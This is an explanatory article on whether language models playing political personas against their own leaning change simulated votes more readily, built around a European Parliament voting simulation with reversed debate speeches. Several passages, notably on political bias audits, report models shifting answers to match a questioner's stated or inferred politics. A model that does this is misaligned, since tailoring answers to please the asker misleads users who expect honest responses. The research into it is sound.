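# Are language models easier to persuade when they play a political role against their own bias?

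## What is a simulated political agent, and what is a model's own bias?

A simulated political agent is a large language model that a researcher has told to answer as somebody in politics, such as a member of parliament, a party supporter or an undecided voter. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Researchers collect the agent's votes, survey answers or speeches and compare them with what real people did, or use them in place of responses from people they cannot reach. The same model can also answer political questions without a role, and its own bias is the political leaning those answers often show. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, suggested that a model is easier to persuade while it plays somebody whose politics run against that leaning.

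### One model, many agents

The instruction that creates an agent is a persona prompt, and the identity it describes is the persona. An invented example for a vote in parliament:

> You are a 52-year-old member of the European Parliament for Austria. You belong to the Greens. Parliament is about to vote on a law to reduce packaging waste. Other members gave these speeches: [speeches]. Vote FOR, AGAINST or ABSTENTION.

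Only the text around the question changes from one agent to the next. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same. If Hungary and a nationalist party replace Austria and the Greens in the prompt, the same model produces a second agent with no memory of the first. Kreutner and colleagues made agents for 710 members of the European Parliament this way, describing each member by either a short list of attributes (such as name, age, country and party) or a summary of the member's Wikipedia article.

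Some researchers use simulated political agents to predict votes. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, list simulations of roll-call votes in the US Congress, of American elections and of coalition negotiations. Other researchers use agents as cheap survey respondents, known as "silicon samples". Agents can also rehearse a debate. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), a team at KAIST and Seoul National University put agents with Korean census profiles into group discussions, and concluded that such discussions may be better for bringing out arguments than for simulating a real public.

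### Measuring the default view

A model's default view, or inherent bias, on an issue is the position it takes when it has no persona. "View" here means only a regularity in the model's output.

Researchers first measured a model's own bias with questionnaires written for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, a list of 62 statements that places the respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian). The respondent has to choose from fixed answer options for each statement. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that this loses the richness of an open answer, but defends it as practical because millions of free-form replies are hard to compare. But in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models gave substantively different answers when they did not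 have to pick an option. The answers also changed with the method used to force a choice and when the statement was paraphrased.

The early results nevertheless leaned mostly left. Lucau and Voicu describe a 2024 study in which David Rozado gave eleven political tests to 24 models and found most responses left of centre. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng and Yang (2024) used no personas, asked about one topic at a time, and placed most models on the left or centre-left. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that recent audits still frequently find a left-liberal tilt, though the measured leaning varies with topic, wording and local context.

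Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) show in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that the leftward tilt is robust but bears little resemblance to a fixed trait. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass Test, a second ideology questionnaire and 1,540 questions from Pew opinion surveys that real Democrats and Republicans had also answered. All six models came out left of centre on all three instruments. On the 293 Pew questions that divide the parties most, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' in 75–82% of cases.

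Then the researchers added one sentence in which the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican. Across 500 partisan questions, the share of answers closer to the Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%. Some of this difference is a ceiling effect, because a model already near the Democratic end has little room to move further. But the models also seem to respond to an imagined questioner. When the researchers gave no identity and asked which option the questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time.

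The added sentence described the user and did not give the model a persona, so this does not test role-play. But if the model's default view depends this much on surrounding text, a fair baseline for a role-play test has to keep the persona prompt's question, format and background material and remove only the persona.

Kreutner and colleagues came close to that. They replaced the persona with the stock line "You are a helpful assistant" and asked four models to vote on the same 47 proposals. Two of the models voted in favour of 43, a third in favour of 46, and the smallest Qwen model in favour of 39. The first three matched the centre-left Socialists and Democrats and the liberal Renew group best, while the Qwen model was closest to the Greens. The researchers interpret this as the familiar centre-left leaning, but from these votes alone it is hard to tell such a leaning from a general tendency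 to vote in favour. The Socialists and Democrats and Renew approve most proposals, and a rule that always votes in favour also matches them better than any other group.

The same difficulty turns up in a quite different measurement. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, reasoned that voters rarely give a chatbot a questionnaire and more often ask it to write something. Before the Swedish election of September 2026 they took 107 policy propositions and 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and press releases, and ran every combination through six current models. A classifier labelled each text from +2 (only arguments in favour) through 0 (balanced) to −2 (only arguments against). A model's position on an issue is then the average

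$$b = \frac{2n_{1} + n_{2} - n_{4} - 2n_{5}}{n_{1}+n_{2}+n_{3}+n_{4}+n_{5}},$$

where $n_1$ counts the texts wholly in favour, $n_3$ the balanced ones and $n_5$ those wholly against. For the proposal to introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 produced 11, 1, 25, 17 and 20 texts in the five classes, which gives −0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83.

The Social Democrats were the nearest party to all six models, but none of the differences in distance between parties survived a correction for multiple comparisons. More notably, no model opposed any of the 107 propositions in a majority of its responses. The five models other than Grok supported both the third legal gender and the repeal of Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (the latter at +0.79), although the two proposals pull in opposite political directions. The tasks probably explain part of this, since an instruction that counted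 as neutral could ask for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A default view measured this way mixes political leaning with a tendency to go along with the proposition as worded.

### Why "opposed" depends on the issue

A single score can also hide a model's positions on individual topics. In 2025, researchers asked 31 models 46 policy questions and compared their answers with those of 60,000 Americans in an election survey. Models that looked moderate overall often held strongly liberal positions on some topics and strongly conservative ones on others, which cancelled out in the overall score. The researchers found the same pattern when they expanded the comparison to 43 models.

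The issue scores run from 0, the average strong Democrat, to 1, the average strong Republican. Phi 3.5 MoE, a Microsoft model, scored 1.45 on policing and 1.13 on gun control, to the right of the average strong Republican, but −0.65 on climate, well to the left of the average strong Democrat. Its eight issue scores average 0.28, close to the median voter's average of 0.30. Anyone who saw only these averages would mistake the model for a centrist and misjudge its position on nearly every important issue. GPT-4o scored at or below 0 on all eight issues, so its overall label is a decent guide to its positions on individual issues.

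These results are consistent with the left-of-centre finding, since most of the scores lie towards the Democratic end. But they mean that we can't infer a model's position on a particular question from its overall leaning, so we define a persona as aligned or opposed separately for each issue. Here $d_i$ is the model's default view on issue $i$ and $e_i$ is the position we expect from the persona, each coded +1 for support, −1 for opposition and 0 for no clear position. The persona is aligned on that issue if $d_i e_i = 1$ and opposed if $d_i e_i = -1$.

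Party labels are a poor substitute for this calculation. In the votes that Kreutner and colleagues collected, the far-right Identity and Democracy group voted against the nature restoration law and for the proposal on plants from new genomic techniques, while the Greens did the reverse. If a model approves of both proposals by default, its far-right persona is opposed on the first and aligned on the second, and its Green persona is aligned on the first and opposed on the second. Every group voted for the directive against human trafficking, so a far-right persona is no more opposed there than a socialist one. Kreutner and colleagues sort personas by political group when they call some of them politically divergent, which mixes aligned and opposed cases.

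If the product is zero, the persona goes neither with nor against the model's bias. This is not rare. In the Swedish study, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 propositions, and where a model has no default view, a persona has none to oppose.

Models' default views differ in firmness as well as direction. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tried several prompting techniques and found that only some positions moved. Grok-3-mini was the most persistent model and Mistral-7B the least, and no technique changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar. A comparison of opposed and aligned personas should therefore use the same model and the same issues for both. Otherwise, a difference between personas could come from how firmly the default views on each issue are held.

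### What it means to persuade a model

We can say that a language model has been persuaded if its output changes when the arguments in the prompt change and the persona, issue and instructions stay the same. This definition doesn't require us to suppose that a belief changed first, as we usually do when a person changes their vote after a debate. If the output is a vote, the change is called vote switching, and its rate is the share of votes that differ under the new arguments.

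The definition makes no claim about what the model believes, or whether it believes anything. It also needs a correction for chance, because models usually pick their words with some randomness. Kreutner and colleagues ran every prompt three times and got the same vote all three times in 87.1% of cases. In the rest, the vote changed even though the arguments had not, so a switching rate is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds the rate produced by repetition alone.

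The hypothesis is that changing the arguments in the prompt makes a model switch its simulated vote more often when its persona opposes the model's own bias on the issue than when the persona shares it. In the words of Kreutner and colleagues, this mismatch would leave models "more susceptible to persuasion when confronted with different arguments".

Whether that would be a fault in a simulation depends on the people it represents, some of whom do change their minds. The standard is fidelity, meaning how closely an agent matches those people. Fidelity of positions is whether the agent holds the same views, for example whether a simulated Green votes as the real one did. Fidelity of changes of mind is whether, after hearing the same argument, the agent shifts when the real person does, in the same direction and about as far. An agent can have the first kind without the second if it reproduces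 a voter's opinion perfectly but drops it at an objection that the voter would have resisted.

Most of the encouraging evidence about simulated agents concerns the positions they hold. Kreutner and colleagues cite agents built from long interviews with human subjects. The agents' answers to a standard American social survey matched their subjects' answers 85% as well as the subjects matched their own answers two weeks later. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) points out that it is less clear whether agents also resemble people in how their views change or hold under a particular argument.

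To test whether simulated agents change their opinions as people do, researchers need people's opinions from before and after a discussion. In the benchmark *DEBATE* (2025), participants rated their agreement with a statement, discussed it with others for three rounds, and gave their opinion again. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared agents with individual people. Each of 391 people rated a topic such as universal basic income, read three messages from peers and rated it again. An agent given that person's profile and the same messages then had to reproduce the second rating. Comparing individuals was important because the overall distribution of people's ratings hardly changed, so agents that never changed their answers would have looked accurate on average even if they missed every person who did change.

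Agents can also make the opposite error and change position too much. The Korean agents in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* replied to one another's arguments and frequently changed position, which looks like deliberation. The researchers also built agents from real respondents to a 2017 deliberative poll on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors. The poll surveyed the same citizens before and after they discussed the issue, but the agents reproduced neither the citizens' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed between surveys.

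## What did the European Parliament experiment find?

The idea that language models are easier to persuade when they play a persona opposed to their own bias came from an experiment on whether a model can predict a politician's votes from a little public information about that politician. Kreutner and colleagues rewrote the debates in their prompts to check one possible source of error, and found that some simulated members changed their votes far more than others.

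### Setting up the simulation

The researchers used roll-call votes, the only kind for which the European Parliament publishes how each member voted. They picked 47 votes from 2024 that each had a press release and its own debate, which they took as a sign of importance. This rule excluded the votes on the Migration and Asylum package, because members had discussed the whole package in one joint debate. The sample therefore lacks migration, one of the far right's main subjects.

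The dataset has 27,770 votes, of which about 77% were in favour, 17% against and 6% abstentions. It would have 33,370 if all 710 members had voted every time.

Most members belonged to one of seven political groups. From left to right, these were The Left (GUE/NGL), the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the Greens (Greens/EFA), the liberal Renew Europe, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and the far-right Identity and Democracy (ID). This order is approximate because alliances change from issue to issue.

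The researchers tested two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Llama3-70B and Qwen-72B have about 70 billion parameters, and Llama3-8B and Qwen-7B have about a tenth as many. According to Meta, Llama's training data ended before the first of the 47 votes was held on 16 January 2024, so it should not include the results. Alibaba has not disclosed when Qwen2.5's training data ended. The researchers thought that data was unlikely to include the results, because Qwen predicted the votes no better than Llama.

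The short personas listed a member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group. For the longer ones, Llama3-70B summarised the members' Wikipedia articles.

The prompt also had to describe the proposal being voted on. The full legislative texts were too long, and official summaries focused on a proposal's advantages, so the researchers used the speeches in which each group's representative states the group's position before the vote. They machine-translated the speeches, shuffled them, removed the speakers' identities and replaced the names of politicians and parties with placeholders. The speeches averaged nearly 1,500 characters each and made up most of the prompt. Because they were included, the prompt usually contained the position of the persona's own group, without a label.

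The model then answered FOR, AGAINST or ABSTENTION, either at once or after writing out its reasons.

### How accurately the personas voted

The researchers scored the predictions with the weighted F1 score, which measures how well a model identifies each kind of vote and gives more weight to the common kinds:

$$F = \sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{2 P_c R_c}{P_c + R_c}$$

For each option $c$, the precision $P_c$ is the share of the model's predicted votes for that option that were correct. The recall $R_c$ is the share of the real votes for that option that the model predicted correctly, and $n_c/N$ is that option's share of all real votes. A perfect set of predictions scores 1.

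Always answering FOR, regardless of the politics, can score quite well on this measure. This rule identifies every vote in favour (recall 1) and is right 77% of the time (precision 0.77), so its F1 for that option is 0.87. Its F1 for the other two options is 0, so the weighted total is 0.77 × 0.87, or about 0.67. The exact figure is 0.666, which is the baseline the personas need to exceed.

The best result was 0.793, from Llama3-70B with the short list of attributes and reasoning before the vote. Qwen-72B reached 0.789 in the same set-up. The small models managed 0.728 (Llama3-8B) and 0.712 (Qwen-7B) at best. Accuracy varied much more between political groups than between the two large models:

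| Group | Always voting FOR | Llama3-70B, best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.521 | 0.711 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.909 | 0.924 |
| Greens | 0.768 | 0.867 |
| Renew | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| EPP | 0.762 | 0.804 |
| ECR | 0.283 | 0.592 |
| ID | 0.135 | 0.529 |
| Members without a group | 0.413 | 0.596 |

The scores in the right-hand column are higher for the centre-left than for the far right partly because the groups differ in how often they supported proposals. The Socialists and Democrats voted in favour so often that the FOR rule already scores 0.909 for them, and the personas add only 0.015. The personas add nothing for Renew, but they add 0.394 for ID, more than for any other group. ID's baseline of 0.135 implies that its members voted in favour only about 30% of the time, so their personas had to overcome the model's tendency to vote FOR. They did so to a fair extent, though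 large errors remain.

Some of those errors have little to do with left and right. The model correctly predicted a group's majority position on a proposal in 86% of cases, or 90% excluding cases in which the group mostly abstained. It never predicted that a group would mostly abstain, which ID did more often than any other group.

Other errors do look political. ECR personas supported too many proposals to protect nature or cut emissions, as we would expect if the model's own leaning affected their votes. The Left's personas were too supportive of proposals on Ukraine and on digital services that collect citizens' data. ID personas tended to make the opposite error on the environment, voting against measures that the real group had not opposed, such as the one on ozone-depleting substances. This looks more like an exaggeration of far-right positions than a drift towards the model's default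 view.

To see which parts of a persona mattered, Kreutner and colleagues gave Llama3-8B only a member's name, or the name and one other attribute. The name alone scored 0.681, barely above the baseline. Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding the European group raised it to 0.718. Both were almost as high as the 0.728 with all the attributes. The national party helped most with the far right. For ID members, the score rose from 0.222 with the name alone to 0.441 with the party, and was slightly lower (0.411) with all the attributes. Adding age or gender did not help.

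The model was not simply applying a fixed party line, however. Its simulated groups were only slightly more united than the real ones.

### The votes without a persona

Without a persona, all four models supported most of the proposals. Even Qwen-7B, the least favourable, voted against only three and abstained on five. Because the default view is nearly always FOR, a persona is "opposed" to it on almost any proposal that we expect the member to vote against. This happens often with ID personas and rarely with Socialist ones. The models rarely reject by default a proposal that the persona should support, so the experiment provides very little evidence about whether personas would be just as easy to persuade in that case.

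### Reasoning before the vote

With the short personas, writing out reasons first raised the score by 0.021 for Llama3-70B, 0.041 for Llama3-8B and 0.016 for Qwen-72B. It lowered the score by 0.018 for Qwen-7B.

Reasoning helped even Qwen-7B predict the rarer votes, though it made the model worse at predicting votes in favour. With Wikipedia personas and without reasoning, the model voted FOR 95.1% of the time and correctly identified only 19 abstentions. With reasoning, it voted FOR 83.7% of the time and correctly identified 199 abstentions, and its F1 for votes against rose from 0.22 to 0.28.

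Kreutner and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps especially with personas whose votes differ from the model's default. Their scores for individual groups only partly support this. With Llama3-70B and the short personas, reasoning raised the score by 0.063 for ECR and 0.040 for The Left, but it raised the Greens' score as much as ECR's and lowered ID's by 0.031. With Qwen-72B, reasoning raised ECR's score by 0.058 and left ID's about the same.

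One possible reason for the gains is that a language model produces its answer word by word, and each word can influence the next. When Llama3-8B had the full list of attributes, it mentioned the national party in 51% of its explanations and the European group in 31%. A model that has just written "as a representative of the Lega party" may be more likely to vote as Lega would.

But the explanations don't reliably show how the model reached its vote, as the researchers stress. In one of their examples, a simulated Sinn Féin member praises the nature restoration law at length, rejects the claim that it would harm farmers and votes for it, whereas the real member voted against it.

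### Reversing the speeches

Llama3-70B predicted too many votes in favour, and the researchers suspected the speeches were part of the reason. They had the same model classify the speeches, and it labelled nearly 67% as supporting the proposal, about 32% as opposing it and about 1% as neutral.

The researchers therefore had Llama3-70B write a counterfactual speech for each original. They prompted the model to identify the speaker's stance and then argue the opposite, using only the arguments and information in the original. A debate that had been about two to one in favour of a proposal became about two to one against it.

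The published examples show that this was harder than it sounds. In a speech on the repair of goods, a member welcomed an extra year of warranty after a repair and predicted more competition among repairers. In the counterfactual speech, the model kept the extra year but wrote that small firms might struggle with the rules and that consumers would end up paying the costs. The original speech made neither point, so the model had added arguments as well as reversing them.

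A speech on the Artificial Intelligence Act has a different problem. The original speaker supported the law and preferred quality standards to a high-risk classification for generative AI, while the counterfactual speaker wants the stricter classification. A member who agreed with the counterfactual speech could easily still vote for the act.

Three volunteers checked one randomly chosen counterfactual speech for each proposal. By majority vote, they judged that 43 of the 47 speeches took the opposite side from the original. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.800 (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They judged only which side each speech took, not whether it was as convincing as the original.

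The researchers first gave the reversed debates to the models without personas. The Llama models' default views changed on a fair number of proposals. Llama3-70B had supported 43 proposals with the real speeches but supported only 32 with the reversed ones, and Llama3-8B's total dropped from 46 to 38. The two Qwen models did not change their votes.

With personas, a full simulation on Llama3-70B took about 18 hours without reasoning and 81 hours with it, on two high-end graphics processors. To save computing time, the researchers ran the main counterfactual test on this model alone, with the short personas and no reasoning. The weighted F1 score fell to 0.753, only 0.019 below the 0.772 that the same set-up scored with the real speeches. The headline figure of 0.793 came from a different set-up, so it is not the right comparison.

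Many predicted votes can change even when accuracy falls only slightly, because some switches correct earlier errors and partly offset the new ones. For example, if the model had wrongly predicted that an ECR member would vote in favour, a switch to AGAINST makes the prediction correct.

### Who switched

With the reversed speeches, Llama3-70B no longer voted FOR too often and leaned slightly towards AGAINST. Nearly all of the change came from personas at the political edges of the parliament. Personas from The Left, ECR and ID, and those of members without a group, voted against proposals significantly more often than before. Personas from the Socialists and Democrats, Renew and the Greens voted largely as before.

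The researchers repeated the test on Llama3-8B, this time with reasoning, and counted the switches in each direction. The figures are the median percentages of votes that changed:

| Group | AGAINST to FOR | FOR to AGAINST |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Greens | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Renew | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| EPP | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| ECR | 5.1% | 10.6% |
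| ID | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Members without a group | 4.3% | 12.1% |

These medians appear to be taken over the 47 proposals. If so, a zero means that on at least half of the proposals, no persona in the group switched in that direction, though many may have switched on the others. The table also leaves out changes to and from abstention. A persona could move from AGAINST to FOR only if it first voted against the proposal, which Socialist personas seldom did.

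The second column matches the results for Llama3-70B. Most debates had become more hostile to the proposal, and the personas at the edges followed that shift more than those in the centre. The first column surprised the researchers because about as many ID votes moved towards FOR as towards AGAINST, although most of the speeches had become more negative. A model that simply followed the balance of the debate should have moved more votes towards AGAINST.

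To explain this result, Kreutner and colleagues hypothesize in an appendix that language models "struggle to role-play personas that do not align with the model's inherent biases", and so are easier to persuade in those roles. Their version in the main text is that a counterfactual argument can change a persona's fundamental position on a topic when the persona diverges from the model's biases, while an aligned persona holds its position more firmly.

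Far-right personas moved towards FOR with Llama3-8B but not with Llama3-70B. This could be because the smaller model is weaker at role-play, or because only Llama3-8B reasoned before voting.

The pattern also varied by subject. Kreutner and colleagues grouped the proposals by the parliamentary committee that initiated them. For proposals from the employment committee, 83% of the original speeches were supportive, and for those from the women's rights committee, 72% were, so the reversed debates were mostly hostile. Personas from the Socialists, the Greens and even The Left kept voting in favour of these proposals, while personas from Renew, the EPP, ECR and ID were more likely to change their votes.

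This suggests that how firmly a persona holds its position depends on the issue as well as the group. The Left's personas changed more than the centre's overall but held firm here, while Renew's did the reverse. The evidence is limited, though, because the employment category contains only one proposal, on exposure limits for lead and diisocyanates (chemicals used in making plastics), and the women's rights category contains only three.

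### The authors' caveats and later work

Kreutner and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. They write that the setup has "many confounding factors" and ask for tests in a more controlled environment. The length and style of the speeches are two of these factors. In both pairs they print, the counterfactual speech is about a third shorter than the original. It is also in smooth English, while the original is a rough machine translation that is hard to follow in places. A persona that changes its vote may be responding to these differences as well as to the new stance.

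The paper first circulated in 2025. In March 2026, Kreutner and colleagues published it in the Findings of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a conference on language technology. The published abstract includes the same accuracy of 0.793 and does not mention the hypothesis about persuasion.

Nobody appears to have repeated the counterfactual test on 2026 models. Lucau and Voicu cite the accuracy figure and use newer models, including two versions of GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but they asked the models to act as a legislative expert and write the official justification for 15 Romanian legislative changes, without taking a party's side.

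A separate dataset of European Parliament votes provides the nearest thing to a second test of the accuracy results. In *Demographics and Democracy*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) linked about 22,000 debate speeches to the speakers' votes. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read a speech and vote as the speaker. Their test set had equal numbers of votes for and against, so a tendency to vote FOR would not raise a model's accuracy.

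The models again predicted the left and centre better than the extremes, which suggests that the gap in the first experiment was not due only to how often each group votes in favour. But they predicted the far right better than the far left, whereas Llama3-70B predicted the far left better. Accuracy for both extremes improved when the prompt named the member's political group. Because the models were given the member's own speech, the task depended less on playing a role and more on recognising a position the speaker had already taken.

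*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) claims that no existing benchmark addresses whether personas change their minds as people do. That overlooks *DEBATE*, which compared people's opinions before and after a discussion, though it did not simulate a parliament. *Before You Poll with LLMs* proposes giving people and personas the same balanced information and comparing how far each group's opinions move. The European Parliament experiment had no such human comparison, since no real member heard the counterfactual speeches.

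## Does the vote switching show that opposed personas are easier to persuade?

The political groups that Kreutner and colleagues compared match the model's default view to different degrees, but they also oppose proposals at different rates, and the debates reveal more about some groups' positions than others'. Differences like the last two could make personas at the edges of the parliament switch votes more often even if an argument had the same effect on every persona.

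### Two versions of the hypothesis

"Easier to persuade" could mean two things. One is general malleability, where an argument in either direction moves an opposed persona further than it would move an aligned one. The other is a pull towards the default, where an opposed persona moves towards the model's own view when the text around it changes, whatever the new text argues. Kreutner and colleagues do not distinguish between the two, so the predictions below are inferences from the hypothesis, not results from their paper.

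Leaving abstentions aside, we can give each persona a score $s$ on a proposal, which is positive if the persona leans FOR and negative if it leans AGAINST:

$$P(\text{FOR}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

This score is the log-odds of a vote in favour. If the new speeches push the score by $u$ (negative when they are more hostile to the proposal), the two versions predict different changes:

$$\Delta s = g\,u \quad \text{(general malleability)} \qquad \Delta s = k\,(s_{\text{default}} - s) \quad \text{(pull towards the default)}$$

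Here $g$ is the persona's responsiveness, which would be higher for opposed personas, and $k$ is the fraction of the distance to the default that the persona slides.

Suppose an opposed persona is at −1 on a proposal where the model's default is +2, and the debate becomes more hostile ($u = -1$). General malleability with $g = 1.5$ moves the persona to −2.5, and its probability of voting FOR falls from 0.27 to 0.08. A pull towards the default with $k = 0.25$ moves it to −0.25 instead, and the probability rises to 0.44. If the debate became more supportive, both explanations would predict a move towards FOR, so we need arguments that point away from the default to tell them apart.

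The models support most proposals by default, and the reversal made most debates hostile to the proposals, so the reversed debates mostly argued against the models' default. Llama3-70B's far-right personas moved further AGAINST, which fits general malleability and not a pull towards FOR. However, the default also moved, which weakens this evidence. Without a persona, the same model supported 43 proposals with the real speeches and 32 with the reversed ones, so on at least 11 proposals, moving towards its current default would no longer have meant moving towards FOR.

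The switches from AGAINST to FOR in Llama3-8B fit either explanation. Many reversed debates still contained some supportive speeches, and a far-right persona may have followed one of them. It may also have switched to FOR because that was the default.

When a far-right persona switches to AGAINST, it isn't an opposed persona abandoning its expected position. If we expected it to oppose the proposal, its earlier FOR vote was out of character, and the reversed debate brought it into line. If we expected it to support the proposal, it shared the model's default and was an aligned persona on that issue. Where the default is FOR, an opposed persona can abandon its expected position only by switching from AGAINST to FOR, so the hypothesis, taken literally, rests largely on the small model's results.

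### Votes near the threshold

Equally strong arguments can switch one persona's vote but not another's. Suppose the model's own leaning adds 2 to the score on a proposal. A Socialist persona adds another 1, for +3, while a far-right persona subtracts 2.5, for −0.5. Each persona then reads an argument against its current vote that shifts the score by 1. The far-right persona moves from −0.5 to +0.5, and its probability of voting FOR rises from 0.38 to 0.62. The Socialist persona moves from +3 to +2, and its probability falls only from 0.95 to 0.88.

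Both personas were equally responsive, but only the far-right persona's most likely vote changed. Kreutner and colleagues took the majority of three answers as the final vote, which widens the gap between the two personas' shifts. If the answers are independent, the chance of a final vote of FOR rises from 0.32 to 0.68 for the far-right persona and falls from 0.99 to 0.96 for the Socialist one.

In this example, the model's bias causes the extra switching by partly cancelling the far-right persona, which leaves the vote close to the threshold. If "easier to persuade" only means that the vote changes more often, the far-right persona is easier to persuade. But general malleability would require the persona to respond more strongly to arguments, and in this example it doesn't.

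Some evidence suggests that influences on a model add up on this scale. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B, the same small model, up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona such as a psychopath. As examples were added, the probability of a matching answer rose slowly, then quickly around 0.5, then levelled off. They also pushed the model's internal activations towards the persona. A formula that added the two influences in log-odds made predictions that correlated at 0.98 with probabilities it had not been fitted to. This supports the threshold explanation only indirectly, because example answers are not political speeches.

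A more direct prediction is that models should switch answers more often when they are uncertain. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions 50 or 100 times to see how much their answers varied, and then suggested a different answer. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched in 7.0% of cases where its answers had never varied and 77.2% of cases where they had. The averages for all seven models were 10.1% and 37.6%. The effect was smaller on medical questions, and in Olmo 3.1 32B it almost disappeared on two of the four question sets.

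Other results are less favourable to this explanation. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was initially more confident in the answers it kept through every round of persuasion than in the rest, but Qwen 2.5 7B was less confident in the ones it kept. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that initial confidence barely predicted which answers would flip, with a median score of 0.62 where chance is 0.5. Even answers with an initial probability above 0.99 flipped in 52–70% of cases when the prompt contained a wrong answer attributed to nobody. Nearness to the threshold is therefore a plausible explanation for the Llama models, but not a general one.

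Personas that start at the same probability can still differ in how easily they move. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two observers who start with no preference between heads and tails. One has seen one head in two tosses and the other has seen 20 heads in 40, so both predict heads with probability 0.5. After one more head, the first observer's prediction rises to 0.60 and the second's only to 0.51. The paper distinguishes a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the belief is worth.

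The claim that opposed personas are more malleable in general is a claim about how much weight they give an argument. To test it, researchers would have to match opposed and aligned personas on their starting probability, or at least measure movement in log-odds. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures log-odds because its models start with different beliefs. It reports them in decibans, where 10 decibans are a tenfold change in the odds. Sixteen pieces of evidence moved Qwen3 (without reasoning) 4.37 decibans towards the truth, about the same as the 1-unit push in the example above (4.34 decibans). They moved Claude Opus 5 only 1.39 decibans. We can't make the same comparison for Kreutner and colleagues' personas because they published votes, not probabilities.

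The weight a model gives a position may also depend on how the position gets into the prompt. In nine open models, Li and colleagues found that a record of 64 coin tosses was worth 20 to 53 new tosses when written out in sequence, and 9 to 151 when summarised as counts. Something similar could happen with politicians if the model learned about some of them in training and has only a label for others. When Kreutner and colleagues gave Llama3-8B only a member's name, it mentioned the correct group at least once for 55% of the Greens but only 9% of ID members. However, more recognition did not always mean less switching. The model recognised slightly more members of The Left (24%) than Socialists (21%), and The Left's personas switched more.

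### Chance and room to switch

Some votes would have changed without any new arguments, since 12.9% of cases varied across three identical runs. If we ignore abstentions, two single runs would therefore disagree in about 8.6% of cases. Two majority votes, each taken over three runs, would disagree in about 1.2% of cases if every case were equally uncertain, and in about 8.6% if a minority of cases were coin flips and the rest were certain.

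Chance alone could explain ID's median switching rates with Llama3-8B, which were 14.3% towards FOR and 14.9% towards AGAINST. Both rates exceed 12.9%, but that figure is for all personas, and votes near the threshold vary more. If every ID persona had a 0.26 probability of voting FOR, chance would switch about 14% of the group's votes in each direction. Chance would also produce equal switching in both directions, and ID's rates were nearly equal. It explains the results for ECR and The Left much less well, because their votes moved mainly towards AGAINST.

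The small model wrote out its reasons before voting, which probably added to the variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared the probabilities models gave individual words across repeated runs of the same prompt. The differences mattered for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and were negligible near 0 or 1. Longer answers gave these differences more chances to change the text.

Repetition also accounts for much of the change in a simulated debate. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, 14% of the panellists simulated with GPT-6-sol had changed their answer after three rounds of debate, compared with 12% after three rounds of monologue. For Qwen-3.8-flash, the figures were 35% and 27%.

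An even simpler explanation for the difference between groups in AGAINST-to-FOR switches is that some groups had few AGAINST votes to switch. Real Socialist members voted in favour about 94% of the time, which we can work out from the always-FOR rule's score of 0.909 for them. Personas that matched them could move at most about 6% of their votes from AGAINST to FOR. Suppose a fifth of all AGAINST votes switch, whatever the group. A group that casts 60% of its votes against proposals would then switch 12% of its votes, while a group that casts 5% against would switch only 1%, which might make it look very firm.

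This floor effect can't explain the switches from FOR to AGAINST. Socialist personas started with many more FOR votes than ID personas but switched fewer to AGAINST, so the raw percentages understate the difference between the groups.

### When the group's own speech changes sides

Kreutner and colleagues tested how well the speech by a group's own representative predicts the group's votes. They had Llama3-70B classify the speech's stance, then assigned the corresponding vote to every member of the group. This crude rule scored 0.568 for ID, slightly better than the 0.560 for ID's personas in the set-up used for the main counterfactual test. For the Socialists it scored 0.885, worse than always predicting FOR.

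Picking out its own group's speech would therefore help an ID persona a lot and a Socialist persona very little. After the reversal, the same speech pointed to the wrong vote. This could explain the result that surprised the researchers. On proposals that ID opposed, its representative's speech became supportive while the debate as a whole usually became more hostile. An ID persona that recognised its group's rhetoric and followed it would switch to FOR. On proposals that ID supported, it would switch to AGAINST for the same reason.

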